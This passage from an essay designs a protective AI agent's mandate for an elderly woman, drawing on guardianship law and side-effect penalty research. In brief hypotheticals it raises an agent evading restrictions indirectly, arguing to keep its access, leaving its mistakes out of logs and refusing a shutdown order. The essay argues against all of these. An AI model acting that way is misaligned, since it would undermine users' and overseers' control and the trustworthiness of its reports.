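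Fixed rules can only use what a program can measure. Software can check whether a $900 transfer exceeds a $500 limit, but it can't measure whether Ruth understands a loan or is afraid of her nephew. Fixed rules can also be evaded. Two payments of $450 would get past the per-transfer limit, so the program should add up what each person receives over a week. An agent without permission to block the nephew could tell him every afternoon that Ruth is resting, which has much the same effect. OpenAI's new guidance against evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action addresses this problem, but it is a principle the model learns. The permission program can't enforce it here because it can't tell whether Ruth is really resting.

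If the niece receives 30 approval requests a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them. The mandate should therefore require approval only for the few acts that need another person's judgment. It should also specify what the agent does when nobody answers. If no one responds to a payment request, the agent should leave the money where it is and tell Ruth how to pay by another route. If no one responds to a request to call an ambulance, the agent must call one anyway.

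Chandra and Navneet describe a principle they call meta-autonomy, under which people decide what to delegate and can always take it back. People have to be able to take it back without the agent's help. If Ruth has to ask the agent to remove its own access to her mail, and it replies with three reasons to keep it, she may give up. It would be better to give her a switch in the permission program and a printed card by the telephone explaining how to use it. The company can usually change that program too, so Ruth should hear about any change that widens the agent's powers.

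### Penalties on side effects

Principles and permissions don't reliably prevent harms that nobody thought to mention. AI researchers have tried to prevent these by making an agent avoid unnecessary effects in general. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a reward, the designer subtracts a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task. It is difficult to decide what should count as an effect.

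Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1 / |*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

Here *s*ₜ is the situation after the agent acts, *s*′ₜ is the situation if it had done nothing, and the sum covers every situation *s* in the set *S*. *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *s*, gets smaller with each step the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if the agent can't reach *s*.

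Suppose Ruth's agent is tidying her inbox and can leave her old letters there, archive them or delete them. Each step needed to reach a state multiplies its *R* by 0.9. If the agent does nothing, *R* is 1 for the inbox and 0.9 for each of the other two states. If it archives the letters, only the inbox becomes harder to reach. Its *R* drops from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03. If it deletes them, *R* drops to 0 for both the inbox and the archive, so the penalty is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. The agent therefore prefers archiving to deleting, even though nobody told it that the letters matter.

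The comparison with doing nothing is important because a penalty for any departure from the starting situation would give the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that would take sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody could eat it. A home agent with that flaw might discourage Ruth from making new friends.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli put forward attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They replaced situations with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, often at random, and the agent loses reward if an act changes how well it could pursue them:

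*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after act *a*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars make the penalty the same for gaining ability as for losing it. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals, and access to all of Ruth's mail would raise the scores to 15 and 12. The penalty is *λ* × 7 / 20, or 0.35*λ*. Relative reachability would give no penalty here, because the agent has lost no options. The second formula is more useful for a protective AI whose powers tend to grow.

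Both penalties discourage side effects without forbidding them. An agent will incur a penalty of 0.35 if doing so raises its task reward by 0.5, so a designer who sets the reward for preventing fraud too high could train an agent to accept almost any side effect.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to larger game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough for it to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. These worlds were still simulations with clear rules. Nobody can list every situation Ruth's life might reach, so an agent working in her inbox would have to rely on rough estimates of which options each act would close off.

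### Whose options count

Keeping options open resembles the legal idea of the least restrictive alternative, but the original formulas measure the agent's options rather than the person's. Suppose an agent locks Ruth's front door and keeps the code. Because the agent can open the door at any time, it has lost almost none of its options and the penalty is close to zero, even though Ruth cannot leave her house.

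The obvious fix is to measure what she can reach. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues did something similar in *Be Considerate* (2022), where an agent's reward also depends on how well others in its world can expect to do afterwards. The designer chooses how much weight to give them. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), Klassen and colleagues extended the idea to changes in what others know or believe. That would cover a nephew who wrongly concludes that his aunt is angry with him.

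Even when applied to the right person's options, the reachability formula doesn't capture what "restrictive" means in law, because it gives every situation equal weight. If there are ten thousand possible shopping lists, losing a few hundred of them could count for more than losing contact with a sister. The law instead names particular rights, such as voting, marrying and talking to a lawyer, and the formal choice rule also compares rights one at a time.

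*R* also assumes that whoever is choosing takes the best available route, which Ruth may not do. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, argue that a free decision requires a range of options, the ability to evaluate them by one's own values, and freedom from pressures such as manipulation. A cancel button four menus deep is mathematically reachable, but Ruth can't use it if she forgets it exists. A useful measure for her would count only routes she has shown she can follow. It would also include options she gains, for example when the agent explains a form she would otherwise have thrown away.

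Adults with capacity also have a right to close off their own options, for example by giving money away, selling a house or marrying. If the agent treated every irreversible choice Ruth made as a side effect to prevent, it would act like the cautious guardian that Maine's law tries to restrain. The penalty should apply only to what the agent does beyond her instructions.

Given these problems, a side-effect score is a poor way to decide which measure is least restrictive, but it could be a good way to flag risky acts. If the agent estimates that an act would isolate someone or be hard to reverse, the permission program can require a person to approve it first. An estimate that is off by half would still be accurate enough for this purpose.

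### Loyalty and its limits

A guardian owes a fiduciary duty to the adult in their care, and several writers want AI systems to owe their users a similar duty. In 2020, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty", meaning that designers should minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put users' interests first. Benthall and Shekman turned the legal duty into a procedure in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The designer works out the system's context, identifies whom it serves and what their interests are, and then checks the design for loyalty and care.

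In practice the company would have to bear the duty. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raises a serious objection to giving such a duty to companies that hold people's data. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that profits from its users' habits can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. A general promise of loyalty would therefore do little for Ruth. Specific bans, such as a rule that the company takes no commission on any loan or care home its agent mentions, would do more.

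The mandate of an AI system that protects Ruth should name her as the person it serves, whoever pays for it or sets it up. Newsroom America reports that under the Model Spec, developers direct an application within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model subject to those constraints. If a care home builds an app on OpenAI's model, the care home is the developer, so its instructions rank above those of the residents. Anthropic likewise lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against them. That ranking makes sense for an airline's booking assistant, but with a protective AI, the institution that might neglect Ruth could be instructing the system that watches over her.

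An AI system loyal to one person can hurt others. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) trained agents in small simulated worlds to increase one person's ability to influence their surroundings, and found that this could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. The agents had no hostile goal, but their objective gave no weight to anyone else. An agent loyal only to Ruth might similarly tell her nephew's employer that he is a thief, or flood a clinic with calls.

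One response is to give everyone else some weight in the agent's decisions:

*U* = *U*(Ruth) + *w* × *U*(others)

But if *w* is small, a large enough gain for Ruth would justify ruining her nephew, and if *w* is large, the interests of ten impatient heirs could outweigh hers. Lawyers and guardians don't make such trades. An agent can avoid them too by first discarding every act that would wrong somebody and then choosing the best remaining act for Ruth.

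Disappointing the nephew can't count as wronging him, because he is worse off whenever Ruth keeps her own money. Most cases fall under the rule that the agent may do to him only what Ruth could lawfully do herself. The rest involve lawful but cruel acts, such as never telling him that his aunt is in hospital. For those, the agent needs a duty to consider his interests and to ask Ruth where it can.

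### A mandate for Ruth's agent

The following mandate assumes that Ruth agrees to it while she has capacity and that nobody holds legal authority over her. Its only change to her earlier instruction about transfers above $500 is to count several payments to the same person together.

| Power | Trigger | Who must approve | Who is told | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain letters and pay regular bills | A letter arrives or a bill falls due | Ruth, when she adds each regular bill | Ruth, in a weekly list | After a year, unless Ruth renews it |
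| Hold a payment | More than $500 to one person within seven days, except regular bills | Ruth, in advance | Ruth, at once | After 24 hours, or when she cancels the hold |
| Decline to submit a loan against the house | Ruth can't describe the consequences after explanations on two days | Nobody, as she can still apply herself | Ruth, with the reason and the lender's number | When she can describe them, or someone with authority decides |
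| Ask the broker to review a withdrawal | Someone else has asked Ruth to withdraw more than $20,000 | Ruth, in advance | Ruth, before the request | After one request |
| Send a caller to voicemail | The caller threatens to hurt Ruth | Ruth, in advance or at the time | Ruth and the caller, unless a person with authority finds that telling the caller is dangerous | After three days, unless Ruth renews it |
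| Contact her old friend | Serious signs that Ruth may harm herself | Ruth, in advance, and a human reviewer | Ruth first, then the friend, without a transcript | After one message |
| Call the emergency services | Immediate danger to life, and Ruth can't respond or her friend can't be reached | Nobody | The emergency services and Ruth, and her niece after a fall | When help arrives |

The agent may use only the powers listed in the table. It may not search the nephew's accounts, declare that Ruth lacks capacity, interfere with her access to a lawyer or a court, or add powers to the table. Ruth, her nephew and anyone else the agent affects also need a way to challenge what it does.

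The permission program can enforce the amounts, approvals and time limits exactly. For example, it can end a hold after 24 hours however confidently the model labels the nephew a fraudster. Several triggers depend on learned judgment, because no fixed rule can recognise every form of threat to hurt Ruth, or tell despair from a bad joke. For those triggers, the table gives the agent less power or involves a person. If the model mistakes something for a threat, the nephew's calls go to voicemail for at most three days unless Ruth extends the period, and a human reads the evidence before her friend hears anything.

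Under the emergency row, the agent acts on an uncertain judgment without anyone's approval. It will sometimes send an ambulance when Ruth has taken out her hearing aids and fallen asleep. She can reduce these mistakes by having the agent ring her phone loudly and flash the lights before it calls, but each extra minute of checking delays help if she has had a stroke. She should choose the length of that wait herself, after someone has explained both risks to her.

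## Reviewing, challenging and ending the mandate

Ruth may agree to every power in that mandate and find six months later that her agent keeps holding payments she wants to make, or that she no longer needs the agent. Someone then has to check what the agent has done, and Ruth needs a way to object to its actions and to end the arrangement. Guardianship law provides for all of these, though some work much less well in practice than in theory.

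### The checks on a guardian

Under the Maine Revised Statutes' *Guardian's plan* (2018), anyone who asks a court to appoint a guardian for an adult must file a plan for the adult's care before the appointment. The plan covers where the adult will live, whom they will see, how often the guardian will visit, what the guardian will charge and any goals for restoring the adult's rights. A guardian who wants to depart significantly from the plan must file a revised one and tell the adult, who may object. The judge must wait 30 days before approving the revision, which leaves time for objections.

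The guardian then reports to the court at least once a year. The Maine Legislature's *Guardian's report; monitoring of guardianship* requires the report to describe the adult's condition, the guardian's visits, how much the adult took part in decisions and whether the guardianship should continue. The court must review every report, and the adult and others named by the court receive copies. *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (Uniform Law Commission, 2017) calls people who receive such notices "extra sets of eyes and ears for the court". Relying on them costs the public very little, but an adult with no friends or relatives left has nobody to fill this role.

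Because the guardian writes the report, the court may send a visitor (Maine's term for a court investigator) to interview the adult and check the report. The adult, or anyone interested in their welfare, can also complain in writing. Under the Maine Legislature's *Grievance against guardian or conservator*, the court must read the complaint, and must hold a hearing if the complaint gives reasonable grounds for replacing the guardian or changing the guardianship. The court may decline to act on a complaint similar to one it dealt with in the previous six months.

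A judge can remove a guardian for failing in their duties or for other good cause, according to the Maine Revised Statutes' *Removal of guardian for adult; appointment of successor* (2018). A successor then takes over, so the adult regains their rights only if the court ends the guardianship itself. The Maine Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult* lets the adult, the guardian or anyone interested in the adult's welfare ask for this. If there is prima facie evidence for ending the guardianship, meaning enough to succeed if nobody rebuts it, the judge must end it unless someone proves that the grounds for a guardian still exist. This rule helps adults who have had no recent chance to show what they can do.

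A judge may have to reduce a guardian's powers even if the adult's abilities haven't improved. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints the official comments on the 2017 uniform act, which give the example of an adult who gains access to better decision-making support or technology. If an AI system starts explaining medical letters clearly enough for someone to choose a treatment, their guardian may have to return that decision to them.

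### Rights that a court cannot remove

Under the 2017 act, an adult under guardianship can ask the court to end or change the guardianship or remove the guardian, and can choose a lawyer to help them. According to the comments reprinted by the Kansas Judicial Council, being under guardianship "in no way limits" the right to seek court review. A judge may turn down a petition that repeats one from the past six months, but may not refuse a hearing just because the allegations seem untrue.

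The right to a lawyer is of little use if no lawyer expects to be paid, so the act requires courts to award reasonable fees to the adult's lawyer. It also limits what guardians can charge for opposing a change. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, an adult in Maine who wants to end a guardianship gets a lawyer on request, and the lawyer must argue for what the adult wants.

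Most other rights are less secure. Under the 2017 act, a judge can take away the right to vote or to marry after making specific findings, and a guardian can restrict contact with other people for a time. Kansas's drafting committee removed the provisions on voting and marriage because it considers both rights constitutionally protected. AARP's *Adult Guardianship* reports that only a few states have laws protecting people's rights once they have a guardian.

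People also have to know their rights. Britney Spears said she hadn't known she could ask the court to end her conservatorship. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Notice of order of appointment*, a guardian must give the adult a statement of rights within 14 days, in plain language and at least 16-point type.

### How the checks perform

In 2011 a Maine court made Cindy Thielen's mother her guardian. Thielen, who was 19 and autistic, had no lawyer and was not at the hearing, although she later said she had wanted to attend. According to The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime*, she emailed the court from her university dorm room in 2015 and asked it to end the guardianship. The court immediately appointed a lawyer, and the judge suspended the guardianship after one hearing.

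The case then stalled. Thielen graduated, found a job and moved into her own apartment while the guardianship still legally existed. In November 2021 an advocacy group, Disability Rights Maine, took on the case to finish it. Her mother didn't object, and a judge ended the guardianship on 12 April 2022. The suspension presumably spared Thielen most of the practical harm of the delay. But the case seems to have had no deadline, so it stayed open for years after she had shown she could live independently.

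Maine's requirement for annual reports also has a large gap. Guardians appointed before September 2019 don't have to file them unless a court has ordered it. The oldest guardianships may therefore get the least monitoring, even though those adults' needs have had the most time to change.

Nobody tracks guardianships across Maine. When The Maine Monitor surveyed the state's 16 probate courts, several that replied didn't know how many active guardianships they had, and a few didn't know whether the people in them were still alive. AARP cites a 2024 brief that found similar gaps nationally, and attributes them to poor funding, incompatible court systems and the lack of a standard way to collect data.

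The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* found that monitoring had improved overall, but that courts still need more staff and better data, and should review reports more vigorously and visit adults under guardianship regularly. Courts with good practices may have been more likely to reply, so monitoring could be worse than the survey found.

The share of adults who regain their rights appears to be small, though nobody can calculate it without a count of guardianships. The comments on the 2017 act describe the barriers to restoration as "often insurmountable" in the past, and cite a study finding that many adults could not manage a formal petition. Brenda Clough, a Maine case manager for more than 15 years, told The Maine Monitor that most of her young clients went into full guardianship on the understanding that it would be reconsidered once they had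 learned more skills, but that had not happened. Some of these guardianships may still be justified, since many disabilities are permanent. But a person with a permanent disability can stop needing a guardian, as Thielen, who is still autistic, has shown.

### A readable record and an outside reviewer

For Ruth's agent, the mandate serves the same purpose as a guardian's plan. It should also include goals for returning powers to her. For example, if Ruth goes ahead with every held payment for six months and regrets none of them, the threshold for holding payments could rise from $500 to $1,000. The company should give her 30 days' notice before changing how the agent uses its powers, as with a guardian's revised plan, except for urgent security repairs.

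Ruth can't read through a log with thousands of entries, so besides her weekly list, she should get one printed page a month, in large type, showing which payments the agent held, which callers it sent to voicemail, what powers it has and when each one ends. The permission program should produce this page from its own log, because the model might leave out its mistakes. If Ruth agrees, her old friend could receive a copy with any private messages removed.

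Someone from outside the company should also talk to Ruth once a year, without the agent or her nephew listening. This reviewer could compare her account with the log and suspend any of the agent's powers, but not add new ones. A regulator or charity could hire the reviewers using a fund that companies pay into, so that no company could drop a reviewer for finding too many faults.

This need not cost much. If reviewers spoke with each of a million users for 20 minutes a year, they would spend about 333,000 hours, the work of 167 full-time staff. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $17 per user, and perhaps two or three times as much if they also read the logs. The National Center for State Courts' *Monitoring Guardianships* describes a court in Maricopa County that sorts guardianships into low, medium and high levels of monitoring. Reviewers could similarly spend more time on users who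 face many restrictions and have few visitors. They should still pick some users at random, because a sorting tool that relies on the agent's data will miss whatever the agent failed to record.

Reviewers need training as well as independence. Maine has no formal training programme for its visitors. One visitor told The Maine Monitor that when teenagers with intellectual disabilities turn to a parent after she asks them something simple, she takes it as a sign that they can't yet live as independent adults. But a shy teenager might do the same. An untrained reviewer could also mistake Ruth's long pauses for an inability to decide.

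### Objections the agent cannot filter

An agent that handles Ruth's mail and calls could end up handling her complaints about the agent itself, so the printed card by her telephone should also give a number that reaches a person. Her nephew needs the same number, and the agent should include it whenever it tells him about a restriction. Calls and letters from the reviewer, like those from a lawyer or a court, should always get through.

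The reviewer should accept an objection in any form, even "It keeps stopping me", just as an informal message can lead to a hearing under the 2017 act. The agent must not attach a note saying that Ruth was confused when she called, and the reviewer should hear her out before reading the agent's account. Whoever wants to keep the restriction then has to justify it.

Ruth can switch off most powers herself, so she will mainly need a review when she wants to keep a power but correct how the agent uses it. For example, she may like having large payments held, but not when they go to her sister. Her nephew may say the agent mistook a joke for a threat. Each objection needs a deadline, such as a week, so it doesn't stall as Thielen's case did. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the disputed restriction should end.

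### Expiry and shutdown

A guardianship can last until the adult dies unless a court ends it. Ruth's mandate should end after a year unless she renews it. Ideally, she would renew it soon after speaking to the reviewer. Each renewed power should have a current reason, not one copied from the year before. Expiry can do harm, because Ruth may forget to renew and then miss bill payments. The agent should start reminding her two months ahead, and the reviewer should call if she hasn't answered.

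Ruth can shut the agent down at any time. So can a court, or an attorney or guardian whose authority covers what the agent does. The company and the reviewer should be able to stop it if it malfunctions. The switch in the permission program should cut off the agent's access to her accounts. Only Ruth or someone with legal authority should be able to turn the agent back on, since a worried niece might otherwise quietly reverse Ruth's decision.

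After the agent is shut down, the AI company should keep its log for a fixed period as evidence of what it did, and give Ruth a copy. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of death, removal or resignation of guardian or conservator* similarly keeps former guardians liable for their past acts and requires them to account for the adult's money.

### When an abuser is behind the order to stop

Suppose the agent is holding $900 that Ruth's nephew has asked for. He stands beside her and says he will never visit again unless she turns the agent off, and she tells it to stop. If the agent obeys, she loses its protection when she may need it most, but if it refuses, it takes a power she never gave it. A guardian can keep acting when the adult objects because a court has found grounds for the guardianship, but the agent's only authority was Ruth's consent, which she has just withdrawn.

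The agent is also badly placed to judge whether Ruth means it when she tells it to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 1,000 orders to stop are given under pressure, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 16 orders given under pressure and 49 that were not. If the agent refused every flagged order, about three quarters of its refusals would be to people who really wanted it off, some of them because it had treated them badly. The agent should therefore stop when Ruth tells it to.

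Turning the agent off need not send the nephew the $900. Once the agent loses access to Ruth's accounts, it can't make the payment, so the money stays where it is unless she pays him through the bank. If shutting the agent down released every held payment, abusers would have a reason to force a shutdown. The nephew could still make Ruth cancel the hold before she turns the agent off, and no design that leaves her in control of her money can fully prevent that.

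Ruth can also arrange in advance for the permission program to tell her old friend whenever the agent is switched off. The message would say only that the agent is off and ask the friend to call. It should follow every shutdown, including accidental ones, so that the nephew doesn't take the call as a sign that Ruth has complained about him. Someone who fears this kind of pressure might also choose, while they are well, to keep the limit on large payments for one day after a shutdown. The agent's other functions should still stop immediately, and the reviewer should be able to lift the limit after speaking to the user alone.

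If Ruth's life is in immediate danger when she tells the agent to turn off, it should make any emergency call the mandate allows and then stop. If she seems unable to understand what turning it off means, her friend or niece can ask a court for a protective arrangement. The agent should stay off in the meantime. She may lose money while they wait, but otherwise the agent could decide for itself when she is no longer fit to switch it off.

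### When the company ends the service

Suppose Ruth's bank replaces her card, so the subscription payment for her agent fails and the agent stops working. The company sent warnings, but they went to the inbox that the agent used to read for her. Ruth hasn't paid a bill herself for three years. Her electricity bill goes unpaid, and the supplier sends the next warning.

People can also lose skills when they lose support. The Maine Monitor describes Dan Humphrey, a 34-year-old autistic man who helps to deliver meals with his support team. Without that support, his skills diminish. His support comes from people, but someone who depends on an AI agent could decline in a similar way when it disappears.

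A guardian isn't allowed to leave abruptly, although one guardian, April Parks, abandoned dozens of clients. In Maine, a guardian's resignation takes effect only when the court approves it. The Maine Legislature's *Judicial appointment of successor guardian or successor conservator* lets a judge name a successor in advance, who takes over when a particular event occurs. Under the Florida Rules' *Resignation or Disqualification of Guardian; Appointment of Successor*, a judge accepts a resignation once a successor has qualified and the departing guardian of the property has handed over the records, money and other assets.

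A company could follow similar rules. After a missed payment, it should keep bill payments, reminders and emergency calls working for at least 60 days, write to Ruth by post, and contact her friend if she has agreed to that. It should give several months' notice before withdrawing the product altogether. The company may be unable to do either if it goes bankrupt, so it should set money aside beforehand, much as a guardian takes out a bond. If essential functions cost $5 a month per user, providing them to a million users for three months would cost $15 million.

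Ruth should name a successor, either another agent or a person, while she is well. At the handover, the successor needs her instructions in her own words, her limits, any unresolved objections and a list of her bills. The list should go back at least 13 months, or it could miss an insurance premium she pays once a year. Any note that she was "confused" should keep its date and source.

The successor should receive each of the old agent's powers only after Ruth approves it again, or after someone with legal authority does so if she no longer can. For the first month, the new agent could propose actions while only the old one acts, and a person could look into any differences. The old agent's job should end only when that person has confirmed that the new agent works and the old passwords no longer give access.

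Ruth will cope better with any end to the mandate if she stays in practice at paying bills. She could pay two herself each month, with the agent helping only if she asks. She could also set up a direct debit for the electricity bill so that payment doesn't depend on the agent.
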